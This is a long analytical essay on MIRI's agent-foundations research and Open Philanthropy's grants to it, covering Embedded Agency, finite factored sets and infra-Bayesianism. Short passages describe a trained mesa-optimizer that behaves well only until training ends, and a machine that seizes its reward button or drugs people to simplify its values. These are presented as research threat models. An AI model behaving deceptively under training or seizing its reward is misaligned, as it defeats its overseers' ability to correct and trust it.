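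Yudkowsky had sent a more general warning. He expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have cores so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think he could have found them himself. He may be right, and his point is a good reason not to equate difficulty with value. But trivial results look simple too, so a funder who accepts his point still can't tell them from important ones until somebody builds on them.

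MIRI's complaint about the omitted paper was stronger. A game player who learns about her opponents must start by giving some probability to the strategies they are actually using, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". The paper describes a large class of strategies that meets this condition, and a leading conference on uncertainty in AI accepted it. MIRI had submitted it to Open Philanthropy, which told MIRI that it did not meet other criteria for the review. Cotton-Barratt guessed that Open Philanthropy had excluded a related paper because Christiano was a co-author. A review that included this work might well have been more favourable, but the reviewers would still have had to account for the other papers, and Soares did not put the chance of a "good" much above his 40 per cent.

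### Gregory Lewis's reply and the bet he lost

MIRI's defenders blamed "inferential distance", meaning that its reasoning had too many unfamiliar steps for an outsider to follow quickly. Gregory Lewis, a critic who debated Soares online that autumn, thought a much better explanation was that MIRI was on the wrong track or was not doing much good research. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since Dewey and Christiano had both worked with MIRI before, Dewey had spent 100 hours on its agenda, and experts in the field had read the papers. If even Dewey remained unconvinced, Lewis wrote, MIRI began to look more like a mystical tradition than a research group. He was also surprised that MIRI had submitted weak papers when the usual concern about it was technical quality.

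Soares attributed that choice to a miscommunication. He had meant his low forecasts as a warning that these papers were poor evidence of MIRI's technical ability, but Open Philanthropy seemed to have understood only that the outside reviews would be uninformative. He also blamed himself for much of the trouble with Dewey. When Dewey wrote down his understanding of MIRI's position halfway through, Soares discovered that Dewey had not understood many of his explanations.

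Cotton-Barratt's experience gave some independent support for inferential distance. He recalled that people at MIRI had repeatedly failed to explain to him why decision theory mattered for AI safety, and had succeeded more than a year later. But he was only one listener, and a sympathetic one. He also said that their failures to explain other intuitions had lowered his confidence in those intuitions.

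Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, and Shulman chose MIRI. Lewis took some comfort in thinking that MIRI was doing better on a crucial problem than he had supposed. But the bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, which had moved from strong reservations to somewhat weaker ones, and not about whether the research would prove useful.

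### Dewey's case against highly reliable agent design

In 2017, before Open Philanthropy's next large grant, Dewey published his own assessment of the work MIRI called "highly reliable agent design". This work aims for a complete, principled description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. All five results in the 2016 review are part of this work.

Dewey had trouble stating the case for this research in a form he found convincing, and settled on a simple version. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and at some point people may no longer be able to correct it. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason will make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic, so they should work out that account first. Dewey accepted much of this argument. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, that some design mistakes would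 be catastrophic, and that people should worry about any advanced system they could not describe well enough to trust.

His first doubt was whether the theory would ever apply to real systems. He knew of no case where anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. AIXI was the closest precedent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him it inspired their work, but he considered that a much weaker kind of usefulness than MIRI claimed.

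His second doubt was that few AI researchers, even among those who took the risks seriously, had become strong advocates. He thought the 2016 reviews were too accurate and nuanced to blame on social distance or bad communication. Given both doubts, he thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that mature theory of this kind would significantly help people build safe AI, assuming they did little other alignment research.

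But people would also do other research, and Dewey was most hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. Such a system would not need a perfect picture of human values, since it could work out from even a vague one that people do not want their AI to kill them. If that approach worked, MIRI's theory would have little to add. Allowing for this, he lowered his credence to about 10 per cent.

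Dewey acknowledged a problem with his second doubt. He believed MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He trusted the decision theory because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought well of it, but he knew of no comparable experts who vouched for highly reliable agent design.

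Soares defended the applicability of basic theory. He suggested that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents, and Bayesian reasoning still helps people design and justify machine-learning methods. He compared an early mistake in AI design to a decision about text strings in the C programming language that looked small in the early 1970s but was still a major source of security holes decades later. He expected progress on MIRI's problems to give designers a better general understanding, which would help with many kinds of failure, but he did not claim that solving each problem would prevent a particular disaster.

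These precedents show that basic theory can matter a great deal, but they are famous successes chosen with hindsight, so they do not show how often it does. Dewey proposed an easier test, reasoning that if the work was going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should already apply to current systems. He said that attempts to apply them were the most likely way for his credence to rise. The small experiment with fast traders that Garrabrant and colleagues proposed for logical induction would have been one such attempt.

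Few other funders were likely to support the work, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a real difference if it proved important. Despite his 10 per cent estimate, Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out whether it was important. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for that and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

### One favourable review

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years to fund its growth. At $1.25 million a year, this was two and a half times the rate of the first grant and not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had turned down in 2016. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the money was meant to cover half of MIRI's budget, on condition that MIRI could raise the other half elsewhere.

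The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy did not name the reviewer, but described them as a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with similar credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. The reviewer was an expert outside MIRI who would vouch for the theory, which was part of what Dewey had found missing.

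Despite one good review, the advisers' opinions and arguments left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research on balance. But it now considered the case that the research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable "much more robust". A funder can act on that belief while expecting most such bets to fail. Open Philanthropy said that it would not normally make a comparable grant because of one good review, but that it gave this review more weight because of its existing regard for MIRI's thoughtfulness, values and history. It had also made several other grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI.

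An outside expert could appreciate MIRI's work when the result was strong enough, which makes it less likely that inferential distance was the main reason for the cool reviews of 2016. The simpler explanation is that those papers were slight, as Soares partly conceded. Lewis inferred from the slight papers that the group was unproductive, but this also looks less convincing, because the group was about to publish its best theorem. Open Philanthropy knew about that theorem in 2016 and knew that MIRI considered it more impressive than the older work, but it reserved judgment until it could read a full write-up.

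The first grant cannot take credit for logical induction, which MIRI had presented to Dewey and Christiano before Open Philanthropy made its decision.

### The committee's grants of 2019 and 2020

After 2017 Open Philanthropy began using a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers to divide a fixed budget among several grantees. *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members read material from each organisation and met to discuss it. Each member then voted on an allocation, and the average of the votes determined the grants. Open Philanthropy called this an experiment and admitted that it had been unable to vet these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked. It warned that individual donors sometimes assumed its investigations were more thorough than they were.

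The committee's first grant to MIRI came in February 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the amount as $2,652,500 over two years, including a sum added that November. This supplemented the 2017 grant, which was still running. In 2020 the committee awarded another $7,703,750. Both times, Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little and that the committee's aggregated judgments had determined the amount. It published no new assessment of MIRI's mathematics with either grant.

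MIRI said that the 2020 grant was for two years. Together with the rest of the 2019 award, it came to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60 per cent of MIRI's predicted budget. Open Philanthropy usually tried not to provide more than half of an organisation's funding, to avoid making the organisation too dependent on it.

### After 2020

These four grants, plus $150,000 for a project that retrained people to work on AI safety, add up to $14,756,250. EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* put the total at over $14.7 million in July 2022. In October 2025, MIRI's *Top Contributors* listed a total of $14,758,050, less than $2,000 above the sum of the known grants. Open Philanthropy therefore made no substantial grant to MIRI in the five years after 2020.

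In these records, neither organisation gave a reason for the gap. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had not run a formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. MIRI may not have needed more funding, so the gap is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy had lost faith in the research.

By April 30, 2026, the total MIRI lists for Open Philanthropy had risen to $15,925,143, about $1.17 million more than six months earlier. MIRI does not explain the increase, and each donor's total includes matching funds that their gifts attracted.

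Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, personally gave MIRI a much larger sum, $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports the donation but gives no reason for it. Technical research was no longer MIRI's main focus by then (MIRI, 2025), so the donation is not evidence for or against agent foundations.

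### How far the record moved the money

| Grant | Amount | Period | Main reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Doubts about the research, weighed against uncertainty and MIRI's other contributions |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very positive review of logical induction, and less worry about signalling |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The committee's averaged votes |
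| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The committee's averaged votes |

The research record affected the first two decisions. In 2016, doubts about it were the main reason MIRI received $1 million a year less than it might have. In 2017, the review of logical induction helped raise annual funding by $750,000, though some of that increase was because Open Philanthropy had become less worried about over-endorsing MIRI.

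The committee awarded about 70 per cent of the total, and the published reasoning for its grants does not connect the amounts to any result. The annual rate of funding more than tripled between the 2017 grant and 2020, while Open Philanthropy's stated view of the pros and cons hardly changed and MIRI kept most of its new research private. Committee members may have seen or heard about some of that research, since they reviewed material from MIRI. They may also have been responding to MIRI's larger budget or its other contributions. An outsider cannot tell how much each of these influenced the grants, so the size of the later grants is poor evidence that MIRI's research had impressed its funder.

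## Embedded agency: a list of open problems and what grew from it

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019; first released in 2018) is MIRI's other well-known text from these years. It is an "informal survey of obstacles" to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. It contains no major theorem and solves none of the problems it describes. A funder has to decide whether a list of problems is worth anything by itself, and whether this one led to anything.

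### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant compare two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. AIXI is an agent of this kind, and no computer could run it.

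Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller, and her choice is one more fact about that world. The world is too big for her to model fully in her head, and it may contain copies of her. She can alter herself, and she is made of parts that may work against her. Demski and Garrabrant feel they understand Alexei and want to understand Emmy equally well. They divide the task into four overlapping areas.

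Decision theory is about how Emmy can compare actions at all. One example is the five-and-ten problem, which Benya Fallenstein wrote up in 2013. An agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and its world's. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays some definite amount and taking the $10 pays less. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, the search always succeeds given enough time, so the agent takes the $5.

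The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If you can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then you can prove the statement itself. Consider the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing". If there were a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic. A proof would therefore make the whole statement true, so by Löb's theorem a proof exists, and the agent takes the $5.

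Making the agent occasionally act at random lets it learn the results of the other choice, but it can learn the wrong lesson. A security guard who steals once on a random impulse might get away with it and conclude that stealing works, even though an employer who is a perfect judge of character would never hire a guard who steals as a matter of policy.

The second area, embedded world-models, concerns how to represent a world that includes the agent. If you had to map an unfinished road, and the builders would look at your map and build the road to prove it wrong, no map could be accurate. Two players of rock-paper-scissors who could predict each other would have the same problem, which game theory avoids by letting them choose at random. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano extended this idea in 2015 with "reflective oracles", which answer questions about machines that consult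 the same oracle, and answer at random where any definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents that use them still need unlimited computing power. Emmy also cannot rely on realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses a learner considers.

Robust delegation concerns trust between an agent and a more capable successor or helper. Suppose programmers press a reward button whenever their machine does something they like. A clever enough machine will try to seize the button. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the machine should instead judge each plan by its current estimate of what people value. Seizing the button would score badly, so the machine would have no reason to do it. But the machine still has to find out what people value, and it could make that job easier by giving them a drug that leaves them wanting only the drug.

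Taylor's "quantilizer", also from 2015, limits the damage from a flawed measure of value. It starts from a range of actions that people trust on average and picks at random among those that score best. A pick from the top 1 per cent will be overrated, on average, by at most 100 times the average size of the measure's error across the trusted actions. Someone still has to supply the trusted range, and nothing in the design leads a quantilizer to build successors that are also quantilizers.

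Subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. The difficulty can be illustrated by a tester who must check that a program only ever prints 1, but can't read its code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among programs of a given length that eventually print 0, the longest delay grows faster with length than any computable function, so no practical amount of testing is enough in the worst case. Averaging the delay over all programs of that length doesn't help, because the number of programs grows only exponentially, which is too slow to offset the growth of the longest delay.

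### When a list of problems counts as a result

Demski and Garrabrant describe their list as largely a reworking of the 2014 agenda. The best tools they discuss are also older than the list, so they cannot be counted among its results. Reflective oracles and quantilizers date from 2015, and logical induction from 2016.

Stating a problem well can still be an achievement, particularly if an outsider could check whether a proposed answer works. The grain of truth problem meets that standard. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer used the grain of truth condition in game theory in 1993, and MIRI later found a very general way to meet it using reflective oracles.

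The five-and-ten problem looks just as exact, since its agent is a few lines of code, but it is much harder to say what would solve it. It is easy to write an agent that takes the $10 in this simple world, for example by having it look for the shortest proofs first, but that agent may fail when the world's program is harder to predict. Researchers want a general account of what would happen if an agent did something it will not do. Demski and Garrabrant give no test for recognising a correct account, and they ask whether correct answers exist at all.

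Researchers in an unproductive programme can write a list of open problems about as easily as those in a productive one, so the list alone should barely change a funder's estimate of whether the programme is productive. Evidence that people worked on the problems and made progress could change that estimate more.

### From Cartesian frames to factored sets

Garrabrant worked on these problems himself. In 2020 he introduced Cartesian frames, which describe a decision without fixing in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. A frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of options. One can write it as a table. If a woman may or may not lock her door and a burglar may or may not come, the table has four entries.

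*Cartesian Frames* (2021) also defines ways to transform one frame into another, so one can compare different divisions of the same worlds into agent and environment. Mathematicians already knew these frames as Chu spaces. Garrabrant came to think that frames mostly failed to capture time, and developed a second theory that he thought did better.

Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. Pearl showed how to work out from statistics which of several variables come earlier, but his method requires somebody to choose the variables beforehand. Garrabrant wanted to start with only a set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and to consider every variable definable on them. Many of those variables are functions of one another, which Pearl's standard methods cannot handle.

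A variable sorts outcomes into groups, and mathematicians call such a sorting a partition. A factorization of a set is a collection of partitions such that if you pick one group from each, exactly one outcome belongs to all the groups you picked. The collection can't include the trivial partition, which puts everything in a single group. A finite factored set is a finite set together with a factorization of it.

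There are four strings of two bits, 00, 01, 10 and 11. "First bit" and "second bit" factorize this set, because each combination of their values gives exactly one string. "First bit" and "match" also factorize it, where "match" records whether the two bits are equal. All three together do not, because some combinations give no string, such as both bits being 0 and "match" recording that they differ.

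Garrabrant defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that determines it. One variable comes strictly before another if its history is only part of the other's. Now suppose the data show that the first bit is independent of "match", and that the bits are sometimes equal and sometimes not. Garrabrant proves that the first bit then comes strictly before the second.

Independence here means that the histories of the first bit and "match" share no factors. You can work out the first bit from the second bit and "match", so every factor in the first bit's history must be in the history of one of those two. Since it can't be in the history of "match", it must be in the second bit's. The same argument, with the first bit and "match" exchanged, shows that the second bit's history also contains the whole history of "match". That history isn't empty, because "match" varies, and it shares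 no factors with the first bit's. The second bit's history therefore contains everything in the first bit's and at least one more factor.

For example, suppose someone sets the first bit to 1 with probability 0.6 and then, separately, makes the second bit match it with probability 0.7. The second bit will be 1 in 54 per cent of cases, and both bits will be 1 in 42 per cent. If the bits were independent, both would be 1 in only about 32 per cent. Whether the bits match is independent of the first bit but not of the second, so we can tell from the statistics alone which bit was derived.

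By the main theorem, two variables have histories with nothing in common, given each value of a third variable, exactly when the two variables are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. This is Garrabrant's counterpart to a central theorem about Pearl's causal graphs.

If both bits come from fair coins, each of the three variables is independent of each of the others, and no factored set can represent that. Garrabrant had hoped to infer causal relations among mathematical facts from a logical inductor's probabilities, but he expects near-even splits like this to be common among those probabilities and doesn't know how to deal with them.

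### What the theory gives back to the list

One puzzle from *Embedded Agency* shows what factored sets might contribute. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who is good at reasoning about her. Bob then gives his probability that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that number in dollars. Showing a low card costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 when she draws a high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses 25 cents.

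Garrabrant's definition of observation explains the trap. An agent observes a fact if its choice cannot affect whether the fact is true and, when the fact is false, affects nothing the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the fact were true. Alice fails the second condition, because what she does with a low card affects what Bob believes when her card is high.

The definition is exact and fits the case, but it does not specify how an agent should choose. Garrabrant calls this part of his paper much more speculative than the rest and thinks it very likely that some of its ideas will be dead ends.

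The later mathematics is stronger on another of the list's problems. Demski and Garrabrant had complained that we seem to need separate causal models for different levels of detail. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restate the theory of factored sets and show why a single causal graph usually cannot cover two levels. For example, the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and a thermometer reading depends on the temperature plus some random error. Once you know the temperature, the energies add no information about the reading, and once you know the energies, the temperature adds none either. The rules for causal graphs would then imply that the reading is independent of both, which is false. A factored space model can represent all three variables, and one can convert any causal graph into such a model without losing the independences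 it represents.

Garrabrant and colleagues also separate independence that comes from the structure of a process from independence that comes from lucky numbers. With two fair coins, the first coin is independent of whether the coins match. If the second coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time, it no longer is. (They bias the first coin in their own example, which would leave the independence intact, but the slip doesn't affect the theorem.)

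This is real progress on modelling a world at several levels, though it gives no rule for when an agent short of computing time should switch between them. It is weaker as evidence of uptake. Four of the six authors list MIRI as an affiliation. The other two, Leon Lang and Holger Dell, list only universities. According to the paper, Lang worked on the exposition of the main proof, and Dell gave guidance and edited. The paper does not cite *Embedded Agency*, although Garrabrant's 2021 paper does. The later work's descent from *Embedded Agency* is well documented, but so far it has been done mostly by Garrabrant and people who worked with him.

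### Subsystem alignment and learned optimisation

The case that the list influenced practical safety research rests on subsystem alignment. Engineers get a good translation program by writing a program that searches for one, rather than writing it by hand. If the search is powerful enough and the problem rich enough, the search may find a program that itself pursues some objective. Demski and Garrabrant call the original search the base optimizer and the program it finds a mesa-optimizer. A base optimizer whose objective is pizza might produce a mesa-optimizer whose objective is kneading dough. The two objectives can agree throughout training and diverge afterwards. A mesa-optimizer that understands its situation might behave well only until training ends.

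*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, is about this problem. Demski and Garrabrant refer readers to it for a detailed account. These links show that the list and the paper share people, ideas and vocabulary, but not that the list produced the paper, since the list cites the paper. Demski and Garrabrant also credit Yudkowsky with noting the problem in 2015 and trace the idea of a machine that behaves well until deployment to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book.

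Researchers who run experiments on deceptive behaviour in trained models have since adopted some of the 2019 paper's terms, which suggests they found the terms useful. Crediting the list with their experiments would also require evidence that, without it, they would have missed the problem or noticed it later. The shared author and shared terms are not evidence of that, so this part of the list's influence is only asserted.

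### Work in 2026 and the case against the list

People are still working on these problems. The first projects of Resolution's agent foundations team, which includes Demski and Garrabrant, fit three of the four areas: work on concepts falls under embedded world-models, work on trust under robust delegation, and work on game theory under decision theory. These projects are plans, mostly made by people who were already at MIRI. Levine's open problem about cooperating programs is better evidence of outside interest.

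A sceptic can answer that interesting problems may occupy clever people for decades and lead nowhere. The puzzles might come from the formal tools rather than from agency itself. People have no trouble taking the $10, and their brains evolved through brute-force search, so no understanding of these problems was needed to build them. Demski and Garrabrant raise both points themselves. They reply that people are doing something when they choose, and that nobody can yet say what it is.

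That is a good reason to be curious but a weaker one to expect safer AI. Demski and Garrabrant, like Soares, mostly decline to connect particular problems with particular failures, so it is hard to say what evidence would count against the list.

A funder can learn more from narrower questions. In 2021, Garrabrant left one open that a mathematician with no opinion about AI could settle: given a list of which variables are independent, can an algorithm always decide whether one variable must come before another?

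## Infra-Bayesianism: a theory built in stages since 2020

*Embedded Agency* offers no remedy for failures of realizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy, who wrote the *Optimal Predictors* draft that Open Philanthropy reviewed in 2016, has been working on one with Alexander Appel. They published their theory, infra-Bayesianism, as a series of forum posts in 2020. The first formal write-up came in 2024 and the first peer-reviewed paper in 2025. A funder evaluating the programme in 2022 would have found a lot of difficult mathematics but no papers on the theory.

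### Why realizability fails

If a Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and one of them is exactly right, then under suitable conditions it will end up doing about as well as if it had known the right one from the start. This guarantee doesn't hold if all the hypotheses are wrong. The learner's probabilities still add up to 1, so ruling out one wrong hypothesis makes it more confident in the others, and it can become confident of something false.

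Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realizability is often unrealistic for an agent in the physical world. An exact description of the world would need an astronomical number of states, and predicting what happens next would take far more computing power than the agent has. Other agents add to the difficulty, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, she never finishes. Reflective oracles avoid this loop, but Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that every agent has to use the same oracle, as if one designer had made them compatible.

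A common alternative is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and tries to match the best strategy in some class. It works for many prediction tasks, but in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards, it usually needs an unmanageable amount of data (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026, *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*).

Vinayak Pathak accepts that a learner cannot simulate a process more complex than itself, but he is unsure when learning requires an exact simulation. Infra-Bayesianism is one account of how to learn without one.

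### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Appel set out the idea in August 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Suppose every other bit in a stream is 0 and the rest follow no pattern that the learner could compute. An ordinary hypothesis has to give a probability for every bit, so any hypothesis the learner can handle will be wrong about the rest. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, in this case all those in which every other bit is 0. The learner can find out that this hypothesis holds, and use it, without assigning probabilities to the remaining bits.

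The set has to be closed and convex, meaning it includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members. Adding mixtures never changes the worst case. The agent puts no probabilities on the members of the set. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any member, and it chooses the plan for which this figure is highest. Kosoy and Appel call whatever picks the worst member "Murphy".

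Sets of this kind, called credal sets, are decades older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduces them with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People will usually pay more to bet on red from the first urn than from the second, and the same people will also pay more to bet on black from the first. No single probability of red in the second urn explains both preferences, but a range centred on one half does, if people value each bet at its worst case.

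For example, suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5 for certain, and the other gives 1 with a probability known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.9, and otherwise nothing. At worst, the risky option has an expected reward of 0.3, so an infra-Bayesian agent takes the certain 0.5. A Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the range would expect 0.6 from the risky option and take it. Choosing at random doesn't help the infra-Bayesian agent, since any chance of picking the risky option lowers its worst-case expected reward below 0.5.

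Now let the agent choose again and again, while the unknown probability moves about within its range. Researchers measure a learner by its regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of a benchmark. For infra-Bayesian agents, regret over T rounds is

T × V − (expected total reward),

where V is the best worst-case reward per round available to someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what Murphy will do. Here V is 0.5. An agent that always takes the certain option has zero regret, even if the risky one would have paid 0.9 on average. An agent that always takes the risky option has a regret of 0.2 a round if the probability stays at 0.3, and of minus 0.4 a round if it stays at 0.9.

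So far this agent has had only one hypothesis, so it has had nothing to learn. It could also have a second hypothesis, that the probability always lies between 0.6 and 0.9. If the second is true, the risky option guarantees 0.6 and the benchmark rises to 0.6. A good learner will try the risky option as long as its average reward stays close to 0.6 or above, and go back to the certain 0.5 if the average drops clearly below that range.

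### Keeping to a plan

An agent that reasons from the worst case can make a good plan and then lose its reason for following it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". One of two reward rules applies, and the agent has no basis for assigning them probabilities. The Copy rule gives it 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. The Reverse Heads rule gives it 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, that rule gives it 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

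When the coin lands tails, saying "tails" helps under Copy and does no harm under Reverse Heads. That leaves two plans worth comparing, with these expected rewards:

| Plan | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent should plan to say "tails" every time. But if the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer might score 1 or 0, depending on the rule. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to prefer "tails".

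Kosoy and Appel's update rule solves this by having the agent record what its plan was worth on the branch that didn't happen. Before the toss, saying "tails" on tails was worth 0.5 under Copy and 0.25 under Reverse Heads. After the coin lands heads, the agent adds those amounts to half of what it can still win. The totals match the figures in the table, so it says "tails" as planned.

Each member of the set therefore becomes a pair: a probability distribution, scaled down and restricted to the histories that are still possible, and a number that records the value on the branches already ruled out. If the set has just one member, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*).

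### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. If it expects the agent to also take an open box containing $1,000, it leaves the closed box empty. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment reacts only to an agent's actions, not to its policy, so it cannot properly describe this predictor.

Kosoy and Appel replace the predictor with a set of two ordinary environments, each with a fixed prediction. In one, the prediction is "one box" and the closed box is full. In the other, the prediction is "both boxes" and the closed box is empty. They add a rule that an agent that defies the prediction reaches "Nirvana", an infinite reward. Murphy picks the environment that gives the agent the least reward, so he never picks one whose prediction the agent would defy. He therefore has to choose the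 full box if the agent plans to take one box, and the empty box if it plans to take both. The agent gets $1 million for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so it takes one.

The obvious objection is that the modeller ruled out the inconsistent cases by hand and only made it look as though the agent did so. One of the two authors later commented on the post that the trick, once a "weird hack that happens to work", now followed directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics. This makes the trick less arbitrary, but the agent still gets the right answer because someone has told it how the predictor works. In an experiment, Aryal and colleagues likewise gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. It took one box whenever the predictor was right more than 55 per cent of the time, which was optimal for those payoffs. A more demanding test would make the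 agent learn about the predictor from experience.

### From forum posts to papers

Part of the idea goes back to Kosoy's *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models* (2017), which is on the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*. It generalized logical induction, using convex sets as hypotheses, but covered only prediction. The 2020 posts extended the approach to agents that act. They took five months of work. Kosoy came up with almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel filled out the proofs and did the writing. Two more long technical posts followed in spring 2021.

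By April 2022, the theory had a major extension, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy discussed on Filan's podcast in the episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022). AIXI prefers hypotheses that are simple to state in terms of its own actions and observations, whereas scientists prefer theories that are simple to state in terms of particles or fields. The equations of physics would be extremely complicated if written in terms of the colours at each point on somebody's retina. Infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to remove the agent's privileged position. Kosoy has since used it as the basis for a hypothetical AI system that would learn its user's values and act on them.

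Kosoy's 2023 agenda places this work within a larger programme to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. It starts from AIXI and lists its problems. AIXI does well on average over many possible worlds but is not guaranteed to do well in any particular one, and it can value only what it observes directly. The list also includes realizability and "traps", which are mistakes an agent can never undo. If action A is ruinous in one possible world and action B in another, no learner can find out which world it is in without risking ruin.

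The formal papers are mostly about simpler settings, in which the learner can always try again. In the simplest, called a bandit after the slot machine, the learner picks one of several "arms" each round and sees the result, and the next round starts afresh.

Kosoy wrote *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* as a master's thesis at the Hebrew University in 2024, so it was reviewed by examiners rather than journal referees. In one example, a town's residents drive to the beach or the cinema. The average total number of trips is steady, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the traffic lights themselves. A planner who sets the lights can learn the average total even if they can never predict the split. Kosoy proved that, in problems like this, it is possible to keep total regret from growing faster than the square root of the number of rounds, ignoring logarithmic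 factors. With a hundred times as many rounds, this limit on total regret grows about tenfold, so the limit on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

Appel and Kosoy's paper on robust online decision-making, published in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, was the first on the theory to pass peer review. It gives a general method for deciding whether a class of hypotheses can be learned, meaning that total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds by some fixed power. For bandits, it reduced the dependence of regret on the number of dimensions from quadratic to linear.

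The paper also improved on other researchers' bound for a problem with several steps per episode, from one that grows as the two-thirds power of the number of episodes to one that grows as the square root. But the new bound grows much faster with the number of states. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, it becomes smaller than the old one only after about 400 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Appel and Kosoy also acknowledge that their algorithm is not computationally efficient.

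Kosoy's preprint *Ambiguous Online Learning* (June 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the right answer and nothing that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy found that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible bound on a learner's mistakes over N predictions is either constant, proportional to the square root of N, or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

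The October 2026 preprint by Kosoy and Pathak addresses computing time, which the earlier bandit work had left aside. Their learner starts with a small set of average outcomes it assumes each arm can produce, so its estimate of the arm's worst case is too optimistic. It plays the arm that looks best and enlarges the set when the results fall outside it. For a special case in which rewards and constraints are linear, they prove that a learner can run in a reasonable (polynomial) time and keep regret to about the square root of the number of rounds. No learner can do substantially better, because the special case includes an older problem with a known limit. They also show that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for them.

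These four works use the simplest layer of the theory, hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. None of them is mainly about Newcomb's problem, physicalism or the rule for keeping to a plan, so the 2025 peer review is not evidence that those parts of the theory are sound.

### Objections and replies

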